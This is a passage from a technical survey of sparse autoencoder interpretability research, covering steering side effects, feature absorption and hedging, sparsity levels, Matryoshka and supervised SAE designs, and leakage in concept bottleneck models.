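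Steering with latents that seem related to an ability can also harm that ability. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found, in a small experiment on Gemma-3-12B, that steering with each of the three top-ranked "reasoning" latents lowered accuracy on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. Accuracy fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% or 33.3%, depending on the latent.

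O'Brien and colleagues suggest steering only when a separate classifier flags a prompt as risky. This would leave most safe prompts unsteered, but the latent's effect would be just as broad when steering is on.

### Predicting side effects before steering

Testing every latent for side effects takes a lot of compute, so Duan (June 2026), in *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects*, tried to predict them from properties that take little compute to calculate and require no steering. These properties, none of which is a readability score, include how close a latent's direction is to others, how often it fires, which latents fire with it, and how strongly its direction affects token scores directly.

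Duan steered 300 latents in each of four models and measured stability and collateral spread. Stability is how consistently a latent changes the scores of possible next tokens across contexts. It is 1 if the changes always lie along the same line. Collateral spread is the number of latents in a later layer that change noticeably, divided by the size of the effect on the token scores.

Duan then used the cheap properties to pick latents expected to steer cleanly or messily, and tested them on new text:

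| Model | Stability, clean vs. messy | Collateral spread, clean vs. messy |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.610 vs. 0.538 | 3.49 vs. 4.01 |
| Pythia-70M | 0.879 vs. 0.803 | 0.68 vs. 0.71 (not significant) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.174 vs. 0.214 (not significant) | 0.433 vs. 0.450 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.220 vs. 0.212 (not significant) | 0.209 vs. 0.281 |

The predictions worked for both measures only in GPT-2, and even there the difference in collateral spread was not significant after the strictest correction for multiple tests. The most useful property also varied by model, so a rule learned on one model may not work on another. Each group had only 25 to 32 latents.

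These measures also do not directly capture the harm that O'Brien and colleagues found. Duan used small edits at a single token and did not test knowledge or math. In GPT-2, the advantage in collateral spread faded when the edit doubled in size, so it may not hold under much stronger steering.

A latent that steers a model easily may not be clean. In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured the smallest steering strength at which a latent raised a model's refusal rate by ten percentage points. Crowded latents, whose directions are close to many others, tended to need less strength, with a rank correlation of −0.55 at one layer of Gemma-2-9B. The relationship was weaker in several other settings and disappeared at a late layer of Gemma-2-2B. Khan and colleagues suggest that steering with a crowded latent also pushes its neighbors. If two directions have a cosine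 similarity of 0.5, adding 10 units of one adds 5 units along the other, which helps when both promote refusal.

The same overlap could spread the effect to unrelated behavior. Duan found that more crowded latents in GPT-2 disturbed more latents in later layers, with a correlation of 0.47. But Duan steered every latent by the same amount, and the results of Khan and colleagues suggest that crowded latents may need less steering. To find out which latents are cleaner in practice, researchers would need to steer each one just hard enough to produce the same intended effect, then compare the effects on unrelated behavior.

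## How sparsity penalties distort features

A sparsity penalty can favor a dictionary that divides activations wrongly, as in the earlier example of French and polite text. It can also produce latents that don't fire on some cases their labels cover, so ablating them doesn't always remove the feature they are named for.

### How a specific latent takes over from a general one

Suppose a model represents "starts with S" by a direction p and the word "short" by a direction c, where p and c are perpendicular and have length 1. "Short" always starts with S, so its activation is p + c. Other words that start with S have the activation p, ignoring their other features. We call p the parent feature and c the child.

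The natural dictionary is {p, c}, which needs two active latents for "short". The dictionary {p, p + c} needs only one, because its second latent already includes the parent's direction. Both reconstruct every activation exactly, so any penalty on active latents, however small, favors the second. The "starts with S" latent then stays silent on "short". This is absorption, and it changes what edits do:

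| Edit | Word | Left with {p, c} | Left with {p, p + c} |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | Another S word | 0 | 0 |
| Ablate the "starts with S" latent | "short" | c | p + c |
| Ablate the "short" latent | "short" | p | 0 |

With the second dictionary, ablating the "starts with S" latent removes first-letter information from most S words but not from "short". Ablating the "short" latent removes information about both the word and its first letter. Neither FVE nor downstream loss can reveal this.

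Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, named the effect and proved that an L1 penalty favors it at every step along the way. They let δ stand for the amount of absorption, from 0 to 1. When both features are present, the parent latent has the value 1 − δ and the child latent's direction is c + δp, so the reconstruction is

(1 − δ)p + (c + δp) = p + c

whatever δ is. The two latents' values add up to 2 − δ, so the penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. The proof ignores the growing length of the child latent's direction, which SAE designs normally limit or charge for. Counting that length, the penalty still falls at every step, but from 2 to √2 (about 1.41) instead of 1.

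In a toy experiment, Chanin and colleagues trained an SAE with four latents on four artificial features. It recovered all four when they occurred independently. When one feature (the child) occurred only alongside another (the parent), the SAE absorbed the parent into the child and still recovered the two unrelated features. Absorption also occurred when the child appeared with its parent 95% of the time and alone 5% of the time, with the parent latent's value dropping from 1 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

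### First letters in Gemma

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using a spelling task, where the right answer is known for every word. They gave Gemma-2-2B examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", followed by a new word, and trained a linear probe for each letter on that word's activation. They then compared the probes with the closest-matching latents in the Gemma Scope SAEs and found that none of the SAEs did as well as the probes at identifying first letters.

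In one SAE at layer 3, the latent for words starting with S looked good, with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines the share of the latent's firings that are correct with the share of S words it fires on. But the latent didn't fire on "short", which the probe classified correctly and the model could spell. A latent for variants of "short" fired instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as similar to the probe's direction as the main latent's was, but it fired about five times as strongly, so it added a similar amount of "starts with S".

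Ablating the "short" latent had by far the largest effect on the model's preference for the right letter. After Chanin and colleagues removed the probe's direction from that latent, ablating it no longer had a significant effect. This is good evidence that the "short" latent supplies the first letter for this word, rather than just happening to fire where the main latent fails.

They also measured how often absorption happens. They counted a case only if the probe got the word right, every main latent for the letter was inactive on that word, and a single other latent, pointing partly in the probe's direction, clearly had the largest ablation effect. Absorption was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. It also appeared in SAEs they trained on Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen2 0.5B.

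This count is probably too low, because it misses parent latents that fire weakly and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. The method also stops working after layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because the model has by then copied the letter to the position where it will answer, so ablating a latent at the word itself has little effect. However, spelling may exaggerate the problem, because every word has a fixed first letter, so a latent for a single word is always a perfect child of some letter. Absorption may be less common for concepts with looser hierarchies.

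Even a low rate matters to someone monitoring a model. A latent for deceptive behavior could look reliable on the examples a researcher reads but fail to activate on one kind of deception. Ordinary feature splitting is less of a concern. In one SAE, Chanin and colleagues found separate latents for words starting with lowercase "l" and uppercase "L", but both were easy to find and together they covered the letter.

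### When one parent replaces several children

In *HiPACE*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) use "absorption" in a different sense. They ask when a dictionary would do better with a single latent for "fruit" than with separate latents for "apple", "banana" and "pear".

In their model, each child's direction is p + αrᵢ, where p is the shared parent direction, rᵢ is specific to that child, and α sets how much the children differ. All these directions have length 1 and are at right angles to one another. With k children present, the activation is kp + α(r₁ + … + r_k). If each active latent costs λ, the two dictionaries compare as follows:

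| Dictionary | Squared error | Penalty | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One latent per child | 0 | kλ | kλ |
| Parent only | kα² | λ | kα² + λ |

The parent-only dictionary has a lower total loss when λ is above α²k/(k − 1). With two children present and α² = 0.5, the loss is 2λ with the child latents and 1 + λ with the parent, so the threshold is λ = 1. At λ = 0.8 the losses are 1.6 with the child latents and 1.8 with the parent, and at λ = 1.2 they are 2.4 and 2.2.

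This threshold doesn't predict when a "starts with S" latent will skip "short", because that kind of absorption keeps the reconstruction exact and lowers the loss at any positive sparsity penalty. A lone "fruit" latent, by contrast, doesn't distinguish apples from bananas, which adds reconstruction error. Zhang and colleagues also make this distinction and warn against comparing results across the two meanings of "absorption".

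They first tested the formula by calculating both costs on artificial data. The switch occurred within 6% of the predicted penalty in all 30 settings, but this mainly checks the algebra, since it involves no trained SAE. They then trained TopK SAEs in 16 settings, and 12 switched within one step of the predicted sparsity level. The other four, all with 16 children per family, kept a parent latent alongside child latents.

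The evidence from a real language model is weaker. Before looking at the results, Zhang and colleagues predicted that, among 50 word families in Pythia-160M, those with a higher threshold would less often have one latent that fires most strongly for most of their words, and they required a rank correlation of −0.6 or lower. They got +0.41. They attributed much of this to family size, because words in a small family are more likely to share a top latent by chance, but accepted that the theory might not apply to real SAEs.

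They then developed a different measure, which compares how closely the dictionary's directions match a family's parent and child directions. They settled on this measure before applying it to new families, and found correlations of −0.61 at one layer and −0.91 at another. Families with shuffled members did not reproduce these correlations. Using new families makes this a fair test of the second measure, but only an indirect test of the formula. The SAEs were TopK models with no penalty λ, the calculation used the size of each family instead of the number of children present, and the two layers needed different versions of the measure.

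### Hedging in dictionaries that are too small

Absorption happens when both features have latents. If a dictionary has too few latents for all the features, squared error causes another distortion, which *Feature Hedging* (Chanin, Dulka and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) calls hedging. In hedging, a latent for one feature picks up part of a correlated feature that has no latent of its own.

In one of their examples, feature p occurs alone 30% of the time and together with feature c 10% of the time, and the SAE has a single latent. If the latent's direction is p, the squared error is 0 when p is alone and 1 when c is also present, for an average of 0.10. The best direction is about p + 0.3c, which has an error of 0.08 on p alone and 0.45 on both, for an average of 0.07.

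This latent is worse for editing. Steering with it adds some of c as well as p. Ablating it when only p is present leaves about 0.08p − 0.28c, so the edit subtracts some of c from an activation that didn't contain it.

If two features tend not to occur together, the latent for one includes a negative component of the other. This mixing of correlated features is called hedging. A stronger L1 penalty can prevent it when the features have a weak positive correlation, because the mixed latent fires slightly more often, which increases the penalty. It doesn't help when the features are negatively correlated or when one always implies the other.

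| | Absorption | Hedging |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Sparsity penalty | Squared error |
| Relationship between features | One (nearly) always implies the other | Any correlation |
| Latents | Both features have one | One feature has none |
| Effect of a wider dictionary | Worse | Better |

To measure hedging in language models, Chanin and colleagues added 64 latents to a trained SAE and continued training both it and a copy without the additions. If the old latents had included parts of the missing features, their directions should shift as the new latents take over those parts. In Gemma-2-2B, the shift was much larger for dictionaries with 4,096 latents or fewer, but still greater than chance at 65,536. In one case they added a single latent, which came to fire on CSS style sheets in HTML. The old latent that changed most along the new direction was one for "rel", an HTML attribute often used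 to link to style sheets.

Making a dictionary narrower to reduce absorption therefore increases hedging.

### When too few latents can be active

A dictionary can have a latent for every feature and still mix features if too few latents can be active at once. Suppose p occurs alone 30% of the time, c occurs alone 30%, and both occur together 30%, but only one latent can be active. The correct dictionary, {p, c}, has an error of 1 whenever both features are present, for an average of 0.30. An incorrect dictionary, in which the latent for p points halfway between p and c, reconstructs the combination exactly and has an error of 0.5 on p alone, for an average of only 0.15.

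*Sparse but Wrong*, an ICML paper by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), found the same thing in a larger toy model with 50 features, of which 11 were present on average. An SAE with an L0 of 11 recovered all 50. At an L0 of 5, the SAE mixed correlated features in every latent, yet its mean squared error was 2.73, lower than the 4.88 of the correct dictionary limited to the same L0. An L0 of 18 also caused mixing, but many latents were still correct.

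Training with too low an L0 can move an SAE away from the correct features even if it starts with them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw this in a smaller model with a true L0 of 2, where they started an SAE at the correct dictionary and set its L0 to 1.8. Raising the L0 to the correct value later may not fix the problem. In a model with a true L0 of 11, an SAE whose L0 rose from 2 to 11 kept many mixed latents, whereas one whose L0 fell from 20 to 11 recovered the features.

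These distortions undermine a standard way of comparing SAEs. Researchers usually plot reconstruction error against L0 for each new design and favor the one with the lowest error at a given L0. But when L0 is below the true number of features, a dictionary with mixed features scores better than the correct one. Absorption also improves an SAE's position on the plot, because it lowers L0 without raising the error. A better curve may therefore reflect either better features or more distortion.

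Nobody knows the true L0 of a language model, or whether all its features are fixed directions, as the toy models assume. As a guide, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose the average similarity between the directions in a dictionary, which was lowest at the true L0 in their toy models. In SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, this similarity rose sharply once L0 fell below about 200. Small groups of latents also detected labeled concepts best at an L0 of around 200. Many public SAEs have an L0 below 100, so Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most are too sparse.

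Lower values did better in other tests. The first-letter latents in Gemma Scope were cleanest at an L0 of 25 to 50 in the first half of the model and 50 to 100 in the second half. There may be no single correct value, because one L0 can be too high for some latents and too low for others. At an L0 of 750, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso saw signs that some latents had become purer while others mixed more features. Their guide is better at identifying an L0 that is clearly too low than at finding the best one.

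They also suspect that a low L0 is one reason steering with SAEs often works poorly, since a mixed latent would push the model toward combinations of features that never occur naturally. They did not test this, and the steering results of Jørgensen and Hansen give it little support, because their denser SAEs steered about as well as very sparse ones.

### Matryoshka SAEs

Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, tackle absorption by training several dictionaries inside one another, like Russian dolls. In their main experiment, the first 2,048 latents have to reconstruct the activation on their own. So do the first 6,144, the first 14,336, the first 30,720 and all 65,536. The training objective adds up the errors, where x̂ₘ is the reconstruction from the first m latents:

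‖x − x̂₂₀₄₈‖² + ‖x − x̂₆₁₄₄‖² + … + ‖x − x̂₆₅₅₃₆‖²

This discourages absorption. Suppose the innermost dictionary contains only the "starts with S" latent, and the "short" latent comes later. If the "starts with S" latent doesn't fire on "short", the inner reconstruction of p + c is 0 and the squared error is 2. If it fires, the error is 1. Training therefore favors a "starts with S" latent that also fires on "short", and the later latent only needs to add c.

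Bussmann and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. In an SAE with 300 latents, one latent fired on female words, including names such as "Lily" and "Sue". In a standard SAE with 1,000 latents, the matching latent did not fire on "Lily", which had its own latent. A Matryoshka SAE with 25,000 latents had specific latents for both names and still had a general latent that fired on both.

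On Gemma-2-2B, they compared Matryoshka SAEs with ordinary BatchTopK SAEs, a version of TopK that fixes the average number of active latents across a batch of tokens instead of the number for each token. At an L0 of 40, the results were:

| | BatchTopK | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Absorption rate on first letters | 0.49 | 0.05 |
| Latents needed per first letter | 3 | 1 |
| Variance explained | 72% | 70% |

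Reconstruction is slightly worse, and at higher L0 the downstream loss was about the same for both. Readability scores were also similar, so someone comparing only those scores would have missed the large difference in absorption. Training took about 50% longer.

Nested training removes gaps from a parent latent, but it also tends to mix some of that latent's children into it. In the example above, the innermost dictionary is an SAE with one latent, for which the best direction was p + 0.3c instead of p. The inner levels of a real Matryoshka SAE are also narrow, and narrow dictionaries hedge more.

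In their study of hedging, Chanin and colleagues suggest offsetting one distortion with the other. Absorption subtracts some of the child feature from the weights that decide when the parent latent fires, and hedging adds some. They gave the inner levels less weight in the training objective and, in a toy model with one parent and three children, found a weighting at which the two effects nearly canceled.

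On Gemma-2-2B, giving each level about 0.75 times the weight of the next larger one improved results on several tests, including finding single latents for labeled concepts and ablating one concept without affecting others. But heavier weights on the inner levels worked better in a test of removing misleading associations, and the researchers couldn't explain why. They also showed that a single set of weights can't always balance every parent and child at once.

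### How the designs compare on SAEBench

In March 2025, Karvonen and colleagues used SAEBench to compare seven SAE designs across more than 200 SAEs for Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-160M. On Gemma, with 65,000 latents and an L0 between 40 and 200, Matryoshka SAEs did best on five of the eight measures: absorption, detecting concepts with single latents, changing one fact without affecting others, and two tests that ablate latents to remove one concept while preserving others. They led by 30% to 40% on absorption and on one of the ablation tests.

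The ranking by reconstruction was quite different. At an L0 below 100, BatchTopK preserved the model's predictions best, followed by TopK, JumpReLU, Gated, Matryoshka, P-annealing and the original ReLU design with its L1 penalty.

Dictionary size had a similar effect. Karvonen and colleagues increased it from about 4,000 latents to 65,000:

| Measure | Most designs | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|
| Readability | Better | Better |
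| Loss recovered | Better | Better |
| Absorption | Worse | Slightly worse |
| Removing a misleading association by ablation | Worse | Generally better |

For most designs, larger dictionaries scored better on the two most common measures, but their latents were worse at isolating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues suspect that splitting and absorption caused this decline. The ablation test could also have produced it by removing a fixed number of latents, which is a smaller share of a larger dictionary, but the decline persisted when they varied that number.

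Above an L0 of 200, Matryoshka SAEs were often no better than the other designs, and the old ReLU design had the best single latents for detecting concepts. The Matryoshka advantage at removing misleading associations also disappeared on Pythia-160M, perhaps because such a small model represents the tested concepts poorly. SAEs did best at changing one fact without changing others, and on one of the two ablation tests, at an L0 above 400, which is far denser than most public SAEs. This fits the idea that very sparse SAEs mix features, though denser SAEs had no such advantage on the other ablation test.

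The two ablation tests measure changes in classifiers that read the SAE's output, without running the rest of the target model. A high score means the dictionary keeps two concepts apart, but the target model may still not respond to the edit as the labels imply. The fact-changing test does run the model, so Matryoshka's lead there is better evidence that its latents are useful for interventions, at least when researchers use training to select a set of latents and swap them together.

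## Extra training losses on the dictionary

Researchers can also add losses that push an SAE toward properties they want, such as having a latent for every concept on a list or learning the same latents in every training run. The target model stays frozen, so these losses can't make it more orderly. They may help the SAE find structure in the model, or give the dictionary a neat structure that the model lacks.

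### The five terms of AlignSAE

In *AlignSAE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025) reserve one latent for each concept and leave the rest free. They fine-tuned the language model GPT-2 (124 million parameters) on invented biographies of 1,000 people. The model learned to answer questions about six kinds of fact: birth date, birth city, university, major, employer and work city. They then froze the model and trained an SAE on the activation at the last token of each question. The SAE has 100,000 free latents and six reserved ones, one for each kind of fact.

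Training minimizes a weighted sum of five terms:

| Term | What it penalizes | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Squared error in the activation | 1 |
| Sparsity | Total size of the free latents | 0.001 |
| Binding | A low value for the right reserved latent compared with the other five | 1 |
| Decorrelation | Reserved and free latents that rise and fall together | 0.01 |
| Answer prediction | Reserved latents whose values don't predict the answer | 0.5 |

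The binding term converts the six reserved values into probabilities and charges −log p for the right one, where

p = e^(right value) / (sum of e^value over all six)

Suppose a question is about someone's university. If the university latent is 3 and the other five are 0, p is 80% and the penalty is 0.22. If all six are equal, p is 1/6 and the penalty is 1.79. The penalty makes it easy to read off which fact a question is about, but it doesn't require the latent's direction to have any effect on GPT-2.

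The decorrelation term is meant to help with editing. If a free latent also fired on every university question, ablating the reserved latent would leave a copy of the information in the free latent.

The answer-prediction loss uses a small extra network that predicts the first token of the answer from a single number, the value of the correct reserved latent. Because the network has no other input, this value has to differ between someone who attended Wesleyan and someone who attended Florida International. The loss therefore rewards the university latent for encoding which university the person attended. This is a form of leakage, in which a concept unit carries information beyond the concept it is named for.

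Training has two phases because strong supervision from the start can produce unstable concept latents. The first 100 passes over the data use only the reconstruction term, so that a general dictionary can form, and the next 500 use all five loss terms. When Yang and colleagues skipped the first phase, a measure of redundancy among the free latents rose from 4.8 to 158.

An SAE trained with only the reconstruction and sparsity terms spread each concept over hundreds or thousands of latents, whereas AlignSAE typically used about one. But the ordinary SAE is a weak baseline. With 1,000 people, six facts per person and two wordings per fact, there are only 12,000 training questions for 100,000 latents, so training put little pressure on it to learn general concepts.

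### Swapping one fact for another

At layer 6, the correct reserved latent had the highest value on every training question and on 91% of questions with new wordings. To test control, Yang and colleagues asked about one fact and steered toward another, counting the swap as a success only if the answer was correct for that person. For example, when they asked where Thomas Heath Stafford went to college and added the direction of the "major" latent at a strength of 2, GPT-2 answered "Dance", his major.

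| Steering strength | Successful swaps | Failed swaps that gave the right kind of answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | not reported |
| 2 | 85% | 75% |
| 10 | 23% | 83% |

The appendix gives a success rate of 94.8%, but 85% is better supported, because the results by strength peak there and the breakdown of failures implies that about 15% of swaps failed. The two descriptions of the edit also differ. In one, the edit adds the new direction to the original activation, while in the other it sets the old latent to zero and replaces the activation with the edited reconstruction, which discards the SAE's error.

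Many failed swaps gave the right kind of answer, but an incorrect one. For example, at a strength of 10, steering from university to major produced "Geography" for someone who had studied physical therapy. Across all swaps, successful and failed, the share of answers of the right kind falls from about 96% at a strength of 2 to about 87% at 10. Yang and colleagues suggest that stronger edits more reliably produce the right kind of answer, but their percentages cover only failed swaps.

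Swaps worked much less well on questions that combine two relations, such as "Who is the friend of the report of Avery?" The reserved latents identified the relation perfectly, but at most 7.9% of swaps succeeded, compared with less than 3% for an ordinary SAE. Yang and colleagues think most swaps failed because each one edited a single position in one layer, while the answer also depends on what the model computed at earlier tokens.

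All these experiments used GPT-2 models fine-tuned on narrow question-answering tasks. A larger test with 91 relations from a public database found the right latent for 99% of training questions and 76% of new ones, but it measured binding and reconstruction, not swaps. Steering didn't make free-form text less fluent, though a judge model had rated the unsteered biographical text only 2 out of 5.

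Yang and colleagues don't report the error of an ordinary SAE at layer 6, so it is unclear how much the added losses worsen reconstruction. With the added losses, squared error at layer 6 was 0.074, about 1,100 times the error at layer 0, but activations can differ greatly in size between layers. They also don't report downstream loss in the usual form. Inserting the SAE improved GPT-2's predictions on held-out questions, but those predictions were extremely poor to begin with, so the improvement is little evidence of how the SAE would affect predictions on text that GPT-2 predicts well.

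### Concept bottleneck SAEs

In *Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), Kulkarni, Weng and colleagues both added concepts and removed existing latents. They started from a Matryoshka SAE with 65,536 latents for CLIP, a model that matches images with text. Only 19% of the latents scored above average on both readability and steerability. The SAE also had no latent for 27% of 4,729 concepts related to its training images.

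Their main readability score compares a latent's activations across many images with how strongly CLIP associates each image with a concept. The best-matching concept becomes the latent's name, and the similarity becomes its score. A second score measures how alike the images that activate a latent are.

To measure steerability, they set one latent to 50 and asked LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, to say in one word what a blank white image showed. They then measured how close the answer was in meaning to the latent's name. For a model that generates images, they compared the steered image with images that activate the latent. These scores measure whether the concept appears, but not whether steering harms anything else.

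They kept the 30,000 latents with the highest combined scores, discarded the rest, and added about 2,200 units for missing concepts. Three losses trained the new units while the old latents stayed fixed:

1. The old latents and new units together should reconstruct the activation.
2. Each new unit's value should match how strongly CLIP associates the image with its concept.
3. When the reconstruction goes back through the new units' encoder, it should produce the right concept values again.

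The third loss is meant to improve steering, but it is computed without running LLaVA and tests only whether the new units can detect their own output.

Kulkarni and colleagues report average gains of 32.1% in readability and 14.5% in steerability across three target models. The steerability average seems to contain an error. For one model, the two steerability scores rose from 0.179 to 0.192 and from 0.177 to 0.189, or about 7% each, but they report an average gain of 14%. Correcting this lowers the three-model average to about 12%.

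Most of the improvement came from discarding latents, as the results for one LLaVA model show:

| | Readability | Steerability, other latents at zero | Steerability, other latents as for a white image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original SAE | 0.154 | 0.198 | 0.203 |
| Discarded latents | 0.084 | 0.144 | 0.162 |
| Retained latents | 0.238 | 0.263 | 0.252 |
| New concept units | 0.323 | 0.231 | 0.219 |
| Retained latents and new units | 0.244 | 0.261 | 0.250 |

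The retained latents alone score almost the same as the finished dictionary. Their high scores are unsurprising, since Kulkarni and colleagues selected them using the same kinds of scores. The new units are more readable than the retained latents but harder to steer with. Their main benefit is that they cover more concepts, so someone who wants to steer toward "mansion" now has a unit for it.

*Interpretable and Steerable Concept Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders* reports reconstruction results only in its appendix, which measures how accurately CLIP classifies photographs from the reconstructed activations. Accuracy is 74.1% with the original SAE and 73.8% with the new one. The paper doesn't give the finished dictionary's squared error or test how reconstruction alone changes LLaVA's answers.

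The appendix also shows why removing unreadable latents is risky. Kulkarni and colleagues zeroed latents of the original SAE one at a time. Among latents that steered well, zeroing a less readable one increased reconstruction error about 3 times as much as zeroing a more readable one. Among latents that steered poorly, the ratio was about 11. The new units have to make up for what the discarded latents contributed, so a unit named "mansion" may also carry information unrelated to mansions.

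### Penalizing large weights

SAEs trained on the same data from different random starts often learn different latents. Jedryszek and Crook (2026), in *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization*, tried to reduce this variation with a penalty that doesn't name any concepts. They added the squared size of the encoder and decoder weights to the reconstruction error:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(‖W_enc‖² + ‖W_dec‖²)

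Their SAEs for Pythia-70M keep every decoder direction at length 1, so in practice the penalty acts only on the encoder. They started with 16,384 latents and counted a latent as shared if both its encoder weights and its decoder direction closely matched those of a latent in an SAE trained from another random start. With 40 active latents per token, the results were:

| | No penalty | With penalty |
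|---|---|---|
| Latents still in use | 16,384 | 1,699 |
| Share of these found across random starts | under 2% | about 35% |
| Sampled latents with a valid description | 300 of 300 | 185 of 300 |
| Steering success, given a valid description | 6.3% | 13.0% |
| Rank correlation between readability and steering | 0.06 | 0.14 |

The penalty eliminated about 90% of the latents, which explains much of the improvement in consistency. The share of matching latents rose more than tenfold, but their number rose only from under 330 to about 600.

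The steering result also depends on which latents are included. A judge model compared steered text with unsteered text, but only for latents with valid descriptions. If the 115 latents without valid descriptions count as failures, the success rate with the penalty is 8.0%, and chance could explain the difference from 6.3%. Average readability scores hardly changed, but they also exclude those 115 latents.

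Jedryszek and Crook give no reconstruction figures for the language model. Loss recovered appears only as one axis of a chart with rescaled scores. They suspect that the penalty helps mainly by selecting a smaller dictionary, but they didn't compare the penalized SAE with an ordinary SAE of about 1,700 latents.

Consistency doesn't prove that the latents are correct, particularly in a small dictionary. In the earlier hedging example, the best single latent for two correlated features pointed along p + 0.3c. Training from different random starts could keep finding this mixed direction.

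Instead of adding a penalty, *Aligned Training* (2026) constrains the SAE so that the dot product of each latent's encoder weights and decoder direction equals 1. Adding three units of a latent's direction to an activation therefore raises the latent's value by three, before any threshold is applied. This makes the encoder and decoder consistent with each other, but the direction may still have no effect on the target model's computation.

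### Adding supervision after the SAE is finished

*CASL* (He, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) studies diffusion models, which generate images by gradually removing noise. It trains an ordinary SAE, freezes it, and then learns a separate linear map from the SAE's latents to an edit for each concept, such as smiling. The map's loss rewards edited images that CLIP matches to the target description and penalizes other changes to the image.

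Because this loss doesn't change the SAE, it can't make reconstruction worse. With 65,536 latents, the reconstructions had a cosine similarity of 0.993 with the original activations. The precision of an edit was measured as the change in the target attribute divided by the average change in other attributes. Using one latent for smiling gave a ratio of 4.5, compared with 3.4 for the best of five image-editing methods. For "big nose" the ratios were almost equal, at 1.06 and 1.04.

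These edits use a direction from the new map rather than the latent's own direction in the dictionary. Training adjusted the new map specifically to produce smiles, so a successful edit is weak evidence that the latent itself represents smiling. The top latent distinguished smiling faces from others with only 67% accuracy, where guessing gives 50%. With 16 latents, accuracy reached 99%.

### Revealed or imposed structure

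In AlignSAE, the one-to-one mapping between kinds of fact and reserved latents comes from supervision, so it may not be how GPT-2 organizes these facts. Suppose GPT-2 has no feature for "birth city", only separate features for "birth", "work", "city" and "date", and each question activates two of them at a strength of 1. A reserved latent could add "birth" and "city" and subtract 1:

| Question | Birth | City | Latent's value |
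|---|---|---|---|
| Birth city | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Birth date | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Work city | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The latent fires on exactly the right questions, although the model has no single feature that matches the latent's name. Steering with it could also work if its direction combines "birth" and "city". So binding can be perfect and swaps can succeed even if the model organizes these facts quite differently.

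The swaps are still evidence about GPT-2 itself, because the same direction led it to give each person's own major, and none of the five losses rewarded GPT-2's answers after an edit. The direction probably works by using facts the model has stored, rather than by inserting a fixed answer. But as with steering vectors in general, it may not be the direction the model normally uses.

Imposing structure has a clearer drawback when a model represents one concept in several directions. Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *Same Concept, Different Directions*, studied models that place images and captions in a shared space. They trained one SAE on images and another on captions. For each of 65 kinds of object, they found the image latent and the caption latent that best detected it. The two latents' directions had an average cosine similarity of only 0.49. Separate training accounts for some of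 this difference, but two SAEs trained on the same kind of input agreed more closely.

Some methods add a loss that makes a picture of a jet and the word "jet" activate the same latent. That latent has only one direction, and the best direction for representing both is halfway between the picture's vector and the word's. If the cosine between those vectors is 0.49, the latent misses (1 − 0.49)/2, or about 26%, of the squared length of each. Lee, Kwon and colleagues proved for a simplified SAE that existing losses of this kind bring the latents together only by making reconstruction worse. They avoid this by training separate SAEs and matching their latents afterward.

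If an added loss raises reconstruction error or downstream loss above that of an ordinary SAE of the same size, it may be imposing structure that the model doesn't have. It may also do so without raising either, because a single latent for "birth city" can exactly reconstruct the activations on questions about birth cities even if the model uses two features.

Distinguishing the two accounts requires an intervention for which they predict different results. Suppose GPT-2 knew when people started their jobs. Researchers could take a question about the city where someone works, add the "birth date" direction and subtract the "birth city" direction. If the model has reusable features, "birth" cancels out, "date" replaces "city", and GPT-2 should give the date the person started work. If each fact has its own unrelated feature, there is no reason to expect that answer.

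*Supervised sparse auto-encoders for interpretable and compositional representations* (2026) imposes the most structure. It defines the sparse concept code in advance and trains only a decoder, so the list of concepts is an assumption rather than a finding. Someone who only wants to change which fact GPT-2 gives can still rely on a latent that passes the swap test, even if the model has no matching feature. But using that latent to explain how GPT-2 stores facts requires evidence that the model combines and separates them in the same way.

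## Leakage in concept bottleneck models

A concept bottleneck model predicts a list of named concepts from its input, then computes its answer from those predictions. The labels are therefore part of the model itself, rather than of a separate SAE. A person can read the concepts, correct a wrong one and see how the answer changes. But concept units can also carry information beyond the concepts they are named for. This leakage often makes answers more accurate but corrections less reliable.

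### Predicting through named concepts

*Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) tested the design on two tasks, grading osteoarthritis and identifying bird species. For birds, the concepts are visible traits such as wing color and beak shape. One network, g, turns the image x into concept predictions ĉ = g(x). A second network, f, turns those predictions into the answer f(ĉ). Training requires images labeled with both the concepts, c, and the right answer, y.

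Joint training adjusts both networks to minimize

λ · L_c(g(x), c) + L_y(f(g(x)), y)

L_c penalizes wrong concept predictions, L_y penalizes wrong answers, and λ sets the weight of L_c. At λ = 0 the model is an ordinary classifier. Independent training instead trains f on the true concept labels, so f receives g's predictions only after both networks are trained. Designs also differ in whether g passes on each concept's probability (a soft model), an unbounded number for each concept (a logit model), or each concept rounded to 0 or 1 (a hard model).

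On both tasks the bottleneck models were about as accurate as ordinary classifiers, and correcting their concepts made them substantially more accurate.

### How a wing-color unit can reveal the background

In a hypothetical set of 100 photos, 50 show marsh birds with red wings, 25 show forest birds with red wings, and 25 show birds with gray wings. The only concept is "red wing". Someone who knows only that concept can't tell the red-winged marsh birds from the red-winged forest birds, and does best by answering "marsh bird" for every red wing. That gives 75 correct answers if they also classify the gray-winged birds correctly.

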